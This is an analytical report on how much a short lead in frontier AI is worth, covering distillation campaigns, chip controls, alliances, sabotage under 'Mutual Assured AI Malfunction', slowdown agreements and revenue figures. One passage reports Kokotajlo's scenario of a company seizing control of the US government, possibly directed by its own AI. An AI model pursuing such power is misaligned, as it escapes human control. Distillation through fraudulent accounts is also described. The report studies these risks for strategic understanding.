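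The best-known suspected case of distillation is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first. Sytsma recalls that R1 appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, despite US export controls. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. The NSA, CISA and FBI later backed the general charge in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They call distillation the core of Chinese developers' strategy. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

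However, the agencies' list of models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and its sister model V3 includes GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1. Models released after R1 may have helped with later versions but can't explain the original. Beren (2026) points out in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 without any examples of reasoning from other models, by rewarding it for solving problems with checkable answers. This version was less efficient and rougher, but it worked. R1 therefore shows that a follower can close a gap within months, but not that it needs distillation to do so.

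Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for 13 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the exchanges produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the comparable training set for Olmo 3, an American open model. The exchanges produced enough data to improve a model noticeably, though the newsletter considers DeepSeek's share negligible. The security agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it announced in July. *Have Chinese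 AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sceptics reply that distillation only gives a model a start, because the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace that practice. Beren, whose own company also distils, adds that Chinese developers could pay Chinese experts to write training data, as American developers pay American experts. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that if these labs lost access to the models they distil, the setback would be temporary, and worst for the independent companies.

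Nobody has measured how well the Chinese models would have done without distillation. The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies. The technical argument makes it unlikely that Chinese progress would stop without distillation. But even a temporary setback could matter, because a three-month delay would double the present lag.

Developers' countermeasures have not stopped distillation. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use, shares them with other companies and checks some kinds of account more strictly. Yet SCSP reports that Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, more than the three earlier campaigns combined. The security agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make those answers less useful for training. In *US frontier AI companies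 warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) notes that a company can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop.

If a leader can't detect the copying, it can compete with the copies. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) shows that the leader can distil its own model and sell the cheap version itself, if its costs are low enough.

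### Do leaks keep up with faster research?

Kokotajlo argues that copying will matter less if AI speeds up research, because spies and employees who change jobs will still work at human speed. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery secret, but its rivals had a whole economy to copy from and decades to do it. A single company might have to keep its secrets for only a few months.

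He still holds this view in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, but he is unsure whether it outweighs the opposite effect, which is that public research speeds up everyone's progress and so shrinks a lead in time. If everyone became ten times as fast, a one-year lead would shrink to about five weeks unless the leader made many more secret discoveries.

MiniMax's quick switch also suggests that distillation is much faster than espionage. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, which gives a leader a reason to keep its best models to itself.

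### Withholding models and chips

A developer that keeps a model internal can use it for research without giving rivals a chance to distil it, but it gives up income. If a company's revenue grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's has, and withholding a model delays that growth by three months, its revenue will be 44 per cent lower than it would have been (1 − 10^(−0.25)). Rivals that sell their models can spend the extra revenue on computing power.

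As a compromise, a developer can release a model only to selected customers. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of large American firms a model that could find software flaws, under terms that barred Chinese and Russian firms. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) estimates that firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their software, relative to the excluded firms. A short lead in access can therefore have a real effect, though the study does not establish how long the difference will last once comparable models spread.

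Export controls on chips limit how many experiments a rival can run and how many copies of a model it can use. The United States tightened its controls in November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes new limits on sales to third-party data centres linked to countries under arms embargoes, and licence requirements for five more countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the rules also restrict remote use of advanced chips.

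The chip controls seem to have held back the quantity of Chinese AI more than its quality. China has about a seventh of America's AI computing power, but its best open model is only three months behind. Some of the difference in computing power would exist without the controls, because American companies spend more. Interconnects argues that restricting chips is still more effective than restricting distillation, because evading a ban on using a model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic adds that distillation makes the controls look weaker than they are. The controls also reduce American chipmakers' sales and give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips, which would eventually make the controls less useful.

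China has proposed its own controls on AI exports. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a draft from October covers 23 AI technologies but exempts those already public. It would therefore do little to slow the spread of existing open-weight models.

### Why weaker rivals combine, and why they often don't

Two countries that would each lose to a leader may beat it together. Under Lanchester's square law, the army of 900 that beat two separate groups of 500 would have lost to both groups fighting together.

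Each ally would still prefer the other to do most of the fighting, and the leader can offer one of them a separate deal. Kokotajlo points out that the second to tenth most powerful countries could probably defeat the most powerful one together, but they seldom try. He expects an alliance of AI projects to be harder still, because it would have to hide its research from the leader. If each of ten members has a 5 per cent chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent.

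Kokotajlo also doubts that a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. In the same period, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo attributes their success to a moderate lead in technology and more experience of conquest and diplomacy. Pizarro, for instance, could copy what Cortés had done, while the Inca had never faced such an enemy.

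Historians such as Alfred Crosby put much more weight on disease. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital before the final siege, and an epidemic had probably killed an earlier Inca emperor, helping to start a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, and that even a loss of 90 per cent of the population would have left the Spaniards heavily outnumbered. Critics answer that a society that has lost so many people can no longer organise a defence. But the population took several decades to fall that far, so neither side should rely on the 90 per cent figure for the conquests.

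The objection about local allies changes the lesson more. Matthew Restall and other historians stress that most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital came from Tlaxcala and other local states that wanted to bring the Aztecs down. An alliance of weaker parties thus defeated the strongest power in the region, but the Spanish, a small member with better weapons, ended up in control. Afonso's case is weaker evidence of a takeover, since he won ports and sea routes but not the large empires inland.

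A company with a small lead in AI might likewise gain power by becoming a valuable ally. In his review, Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and political campaigns, perhaps under the direction of its own AI, rather than fighting it. Kokotajlo's original argument used a forecast by Christiano, who agrees that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily but doubts that a company could.

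### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival that can't find allies can still try sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already in a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, others will disable the project before it succeeds, because the state might use its AI to subdue them or might lose control of it.

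A state would escalate its attacks in steps, starting with espionage and then secretly degrading the rival's training runs, for example through hackers or bribed employees. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' cooling or power supply. It could then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build, giving rivals more time to sabotage it. It also takes only one successful attacker to disable a project. If four rivals each had an independent 30 per cent chance of doing so, the project would escape only 24 per cent of the time.

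To keep the arrangement stable, they propose that states make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that MAIM is the default. It works only if every side believes that superintelligence is close, that rivals will notice an attempt to build it, and that they will act. A government may not recognise such an attempt, because it is much harder to define than a nuclear test, and developers who now do little to hide their work could start hiding it. States have often failed to act even on clear warnings, as when North Korea built nuclear weapons on the correct assumption that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

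Mowshowitz also thinks that missile strikes on data centres would probably lead to full-scale war, which makes the threat less credible. Suppose a state considers war as bad as domination by its rival, and expects a strike to stop the rival's project but carry a 30 per cent risk of war. It should strike only if it thinks the project has more than a 30 per cent chance of giving the rival dominance. By the time it thinks the chance is that high, the project may be nearly finished.

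Covert sabotage carries less risk of war but may gain only a few months, and Mowshowitz questions what that would achieve. But if the leader is only three months ahead, a four-month delay would put the follower a month ahead. The former leader would then have the same reason to attack, so the result might be repeated sabotage rather than a lasting balance. In Sytsma's simulations, weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late, which also suggests that a follower can't safely wait for proof.

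### Agreements to slow down

Rivals can also agree to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Research would continue with the older model during the wait. If the new model made research 50% faster, it could do 90 days of the old model's work in 60, so a 90-day wait would set a developer back 30 days. If the rule applied to everyone, all developers would lose the same time and the leader would keep its lead. If it applied only to American companies, three such waits would erase nearly all of a three-month lead over China. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds that a follower outside the agreement can cause a catastrophe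 however careful the leader is.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore want to include China. Their plan "AI 2040", which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, would delay superintelligence by having both countries make their AI research highly transparent to each other. This transparency would also make a lead less valuable, because neither side could rely on secret discoveries.

Critics say that such rules would entrench the companies already in front. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Whether the objection holds depends on who has to comply. A wait that applies only to the strongest models slows the leaders and helps others catch up. Expensive assessments favor the leaders if a newcomer has to pay for them as soon as it reaches the frontier, because established companies can spread the cost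 over much larger revenues.

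## Judging what a lead between AI developers is worth

Rules that entrench the leading AI companies matter much only if a lead is valuable. So far, leads have earned developers a lot of money, but none has lasted long enough to give one company the whole market.

### What leads have earned so far

In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, together took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, and Google took 7 per cent, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). By September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI was still well ahead in users and revenue.

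The lead has since changed hands several times. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* recounts that OpenAI looked unstoppable until autumn 2025, when Google's Gemini models overtook OpenAI's and began to attract its users. Anthropic's coding tool then became popular, and by spring 2026 the company had passed OpenAI in revenue from businesses. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 and quickly narrowed the gap in coding.

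The latest figures put different companies in front on different measures:

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, June 2026 | 1.1 billion | 662 million | 245 million |
| Share of chatbot users | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Revenue at an annual rate, October 2026 | $50 billion or about $70 billion | – | $81 billion |

The user figures come from the research firm Sensor Tower, as cited in Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT's share had just fallen below half for the first time. In December, International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) still ranked ChatGPT first, but Gemini and Claude were gaining quickly and the growth of xAI's Grok had largely stalled.

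OpenAI has two revenue figures because OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the $70 billion figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic does. That figure gives the fairer comparison, and it puts Anthropic's lead in revenue at 16 per cent, compared with 62 per cent on the other figure.

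ChatGPT's lead in use also depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT received more than 81 per cent of visits to six chatbots in September. Its share of users is 46 per cent. The two counts cover different months and services, but they could both be right, because someone who uses two chatbots counts as a user of each and may do nearly all their chatting with one.

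Benchmark scores explain little of the difference in users and revenue between OpenAI and Anthropic. In late November, their best public models were tied on the Epoch index and had the same list price (Parekh 2026, *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*). Yet ChatGPT had about four and a half times as many users as Claude in June, and Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI. A tie can't explain gaps in opposite directions, so they must come from something else, such as OpenAI's early start with consumers and Anthropic's early focus on businesses.

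Changes in growth are stronger evidence that model quality affects revenue. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than tripled in the next three months and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Over the following three months it grew by only 25 per cent, a pace of about 2.4-fold a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic struggled because people disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though he notes that the season may also have reduced use. If he is right, customers respond within months when one developer's models improve relative to another's.

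### Why no developer has taken the whole market

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, is the most systematic study of the consumer market. It used worldwide app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and did not find a winner-take-all market. When one company launched a major product, the whole category tended to grow, with little sign that the leading assistants took users from each other. Three strategies have worked side by side. ChatGPT has a huge number of users, Gemini supports Google's other products and earns little directly, and Claude has far fewer users but earns much more from each.

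App data leave out most sales to businesses and programmers, where Anthropic is strongest. Market growth also makes competition harder to see, because a company can lose share and still gain users, as ChatGPT did in early 2026. Once nearly everyone who wants an assistant has one, a successful launch will more often take users from a competitor.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts the developers whose models give the best available performance for their price, and finds that the number rose from two to eight in three years. A developer typically stays in this group for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers that can each serve the whole market have to undercut each other, so customers are getting most of the benefit of better models.

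Korinek and Vipra nonetheless see a risk of concentration, as does the OECD, because training a leading model is expensive however many people use it. If training costs $10 billion, a developer with 500 million customers needs $20 from each to recover it, and one with 50 million needs $200. On its own, this difference would favour one or two large sellers.

A shortage of computing capacity currently reduces the value of a lead. Serving another customer should cost less as models become more efficient, but AI agents use far more computing power per task than chatbots do. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had to rent $5 billion of capacity at short notice in the third quarter, equal to 29 per cent of its revenue. This cost much more than the capacity it books years ahead. A leader in this position gains little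 from additional customers, and some of them will go to a rival with spare chips.

The larger gaps may be among the companies that supply AI developers. In 2023, the chip designer Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market for the processors that AI runs on, and three companies had 74 per cent of the cloud market. Developers have found it hard to keep a small lead in models, but a lead in chips has lasted for years.

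Most business customers can also change models easily. Several told Axios that they avoid long commitments so they can switch, and executives at several banks want to offer their staff more than one model. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) notes that many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it. Amazon's cloud also sells OpenAI's models.

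Cheaper models can take much of the leader's business even when they are clearly worse. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on the company's own coding test, against 85 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Suppose Opus costs $1 a task and Ergo 10 cents, and a buyer can see at once whether a solution works. The buyer can try Ergo on every task and use Opus only for the 35 per cent that fail. Compared with using Opus for everything, this solves at least as many tasks, lowers the average cost to 45 cents a task, and cuts Anthropic's revenue from the buyer by 65 per cent.

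The result changes if failures are expensive. Using Ergo alone saves 90 cents a task but adds one failure in every five tasks, so it is the better buy only if a failure costs less than $4.50. An engineer paid $100 an hour earns that in less than three minutes. A lead of 20 percentage points is therefore worth most where mistakes are hard to spot or slow to repair.

### Do memory, data and distribution lock customers in?

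An assistant with a year of someone's projects in its memory may be more useful to that person than a slightly more capable one without that history. The OECD lists such barriers to switching as risks, along with default placement and bundling with other products, but it does not measure them.

Data from users could keep a leader ahead if it improved the product for everybody, as click records do for a small search engine. This effect can't have been very strong in AI so far, because ChatGPT has had the most users throughout, yet first Google's models and then Anthropic's overtook OpenAI's. Data from programmers may be more valuable than ordinary chats, which would help whoever leads in coding.

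Distribution probably matters more for consumers. Google can offer Gemini inside products people already use, and many people in the search experiments kept a new default just because it was already set. But this advantage comes from Google's older businesses and would help it even if its models were slightly behind.

Business customers do not look locked in yet. Anthropic's "net revenue retention" is about 900 per cent, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, but that might be because they like the product or because they can't leave. A better test of lock-in is whether they leave when a rival offers something better, and the slow third quarter suggests that at least some moved new work elsewhere. Switching will become harder if companies give one developer's agents access to their internal records and build daily work around them, because they would have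 to repeat the security checks and rebuild the connections for a new supplier.

### A three-month lead in three settings

The best closed models lead the best open one by about three months. The table shows how the same questions apply to a lead of this size in three settings.

| | Sales of models | AI research inside the developer | Cyber operations and weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the winner? | Many buyers compare quality, price and convenience | Each developer's progress depends on its own best models and computing power | One side breaks into or disables what the other defends |
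| What does the winner get? | Extra revenue | Faster research | Access, damage or the ability to threaten it |
| Does winning enlarge the lead? | A little, by paying for computing power | Yes in capability, but not necessarily in time | Only if the winner uses it to hold the rival back |
| What can rivals do in three months? | Release an equal model or cut prices | Build similar research tools or copy released models | Repair software and prepare to retaliate, but build few new weapons |
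| Which assumption changes the answer? | Customers stay after rivals catch up | AI keeps speeding up research again and again | Rivals can neither repair the damage nor retaliate |

**Sales.** Suppose Anthropic's annual revenue rate of $81 billion would normally grow by 25 per cent in three months, but a clear lead raises that growth to 45 per cent. After three months, the annual rate is $117 billion instead of $101 billion. If the extra customers leave as soon as a rival catches up, the lead has brought in about $2 billion. If they stay for another year, it brings in a further $16 billion.

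A lead also attracts investors, whose money can pay for more computing power. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But its rivals can raise money too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI.

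Losing a lead could be expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, at $70.7 billion for the 12 months from the end of September. Some contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. A developer has to keep its models competitive just to cover its costs if its customers can leave in a week but it must pay suppliers for years.

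**AI research.** Suppose the leader develops AI that doubles its research speed, and the follower reaches the same level three months later. The table shows the lead, in months of progress at the original pace, for two cases. In one, there is no further speed-up. In the other, research speed doubles again after every 12 months of progress at that pace.

| Months after the leader's first doubling | Speed doubles once | Speed keeps doubling |
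|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | 12 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 18 |

For the first six months, nobody could tell from the size of the lead which of the two cases they were in. In the second case, the follower stays three months behind, but those three months come to hold as much progress as a year at the original pace, and then more, until a shortage of chips or good ideas stops the doubling.

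METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic fits both columns, but Anthropic expects more. Rijo reports that the company told investors on 2 November that it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, on the basis of expected future models. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. This is a statement of strategy, and Anthropic has reason to make it sound promising to investors.

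Rivals can respond within three months by improving their own research tools, but a supplier could do more damage by withdrawing computing power. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, and Fried reports that payments could reach $3.1 billion a month. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX did so, Anthropic might lose much of its computing power about as quickly as a three-month lead would run out, although SpaceX would lose the income.

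A short lead could matter most in cyber operations, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Suppose a country's AI finds 1,000 unknown flaws in another country's software, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of giving access to a particular target. The attacker is almost certain to get in. That chance falls to 39 per cent if the defender has already repaired 95 per cent of the flaws, and to 10 per cent if it has repaired 99 per cent. A defender that gets an equally good model a few weeks before the attacker could therefore remove most of the danger, if it can install repairs as fast as its AI finds flaws.

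Getting into one system is much easier than disarming a country. If an attacker had to disable 20 separate weapons systems to prevent retaliation, and had an independent 95 per cent chance of disabling each, it would disable all 20 only 36 per cent of the time. A flaw shared by all 20 would make the attack far more likely to succeed, so how much the defender's systems have in common could matter more than the size of the lead.

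Replacing weapons takes longer than updating software. If a country replaces its drones evenly over two years, only an eighth of them will have the newer AI when a rival three months behind begins its own replacement. The lead would be worth much more if both countries already had the drones and could update the software on all of them overnight.

### Whose lead, and power over whom?

A government does not automatically share in the lead of its country's AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. In June the two were in a legal dispute over the designation, which Anthropic said could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. A government can therefore lack one of the best models, at least for some purposes, even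 when its country has the best AI companies. It may find an open-weight model from another country easier to use, even one that is three months behind.

The government could force the company to cooperate, buy a model from the company's competitor, or train its own. Each option takes time, so an assessor who treats a company's three-month lead as a national lead should subtract the time the government needs to get a model and put it to use. If that takes more than three months and the rival government needs no time, the rival government is ahead.

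Income is also different from the ability to coerce. Anthropic can refuse to serve a customer, but this does little harm to a customer who can buy an almost equal model elsewhere. Anthropic also depends on others who could each hurt it at least as easily as it could hurt them. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, nearly half comes through rival companies' clouds, and a rival's owner supplies some of its computing capacity.

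A developer would gain power over others if they depended on its AI for something urgent and could not replace it in time. For example, a government whose cyber defences ran on one model might have to accept its developer's terms during an attack. That contract could bring in little revenue, while a company selling office software could earn a hundred times as much without being able to force anyone to do anything.

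### Signs that small leads are starting to produce large gaps

| What to watch | In 2026 | A change that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| How long one developer stays in front | Weeks or a few months | It stays in front through several releases by its rivals |
| Developers offering the best performance for the price | Eight | One or two |
| Prices | Falling fast | The leader raises its prices and keeps its customers |
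| Contracts | Many customers pay by usage and can leave | Long, exclusive contracts become normal |
| The follower's lag in months | Short between the two leading companies | It grows although the follower spends as much |
| Access to the best models | Developers sell most of them, with some exceptions | Developers keep them for their own research for longer than the follower's lag |
| Military use of new models | Slow | Armed forces install them within weeks |

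In the market for models, prices are the best sign of what a lead is worth. A leader can gain a large share by selling cheaply, but it can keep its prices raised only if customers have no good alternative. Temporary chip shortages can also raise prices, so higher prices are evidence of a valuable lead only when rivals have spare capacity.

Market figures may give no warning that a lead is becoming more valuable for research or security. A developer that expected its AI to speed up research enormously might sell less of it and use its chips for research instead, so its revenue would fall as its lead became more valuable. A growing lag, measured in months, would be a clearer signal, but outsiders can see it only after the models come out. Evaluators inside the companies could see it earlier, as METR's staff did at Anthropic.

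### Common errors

The most common mistake is to infer a developer's power from its model's rank on a benchmark. A rank doesn't show the margin, how many copies the developer can run, or what people are allowed to use the model for. It also covers only models that outsiders can test. Parekh notes that OpenAI has an unreleased model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra does, so one developer may be ahead even when the public models are tied. OpenAI's measure of text prediction can't show whether OpenAI is the one ahead, because each company calculates the measure on its own data.

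Growth rates are easy to misread when one company is catching up with another. Some of Anthropic's extraordinary growth came from overtaking a larger rival, as You and Bye point out. They suggest looking at the two companies' combined revenue to remove this effect.

Annualised revenue is a projection from recent sales, so it can be much larger than what a fast-growing company has earned. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, but the company had recorded $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of the year.

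High share prices do not show that investors expect one winner either. Anthropic's IPO price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and OpenAI's last private funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion. Investors would arrive at the same values whether they gave Anthropic a 55 per cent chance and OpenAI a 45 per cent chance of taking the whole market, or expected the two to share it permanently in those proportions.
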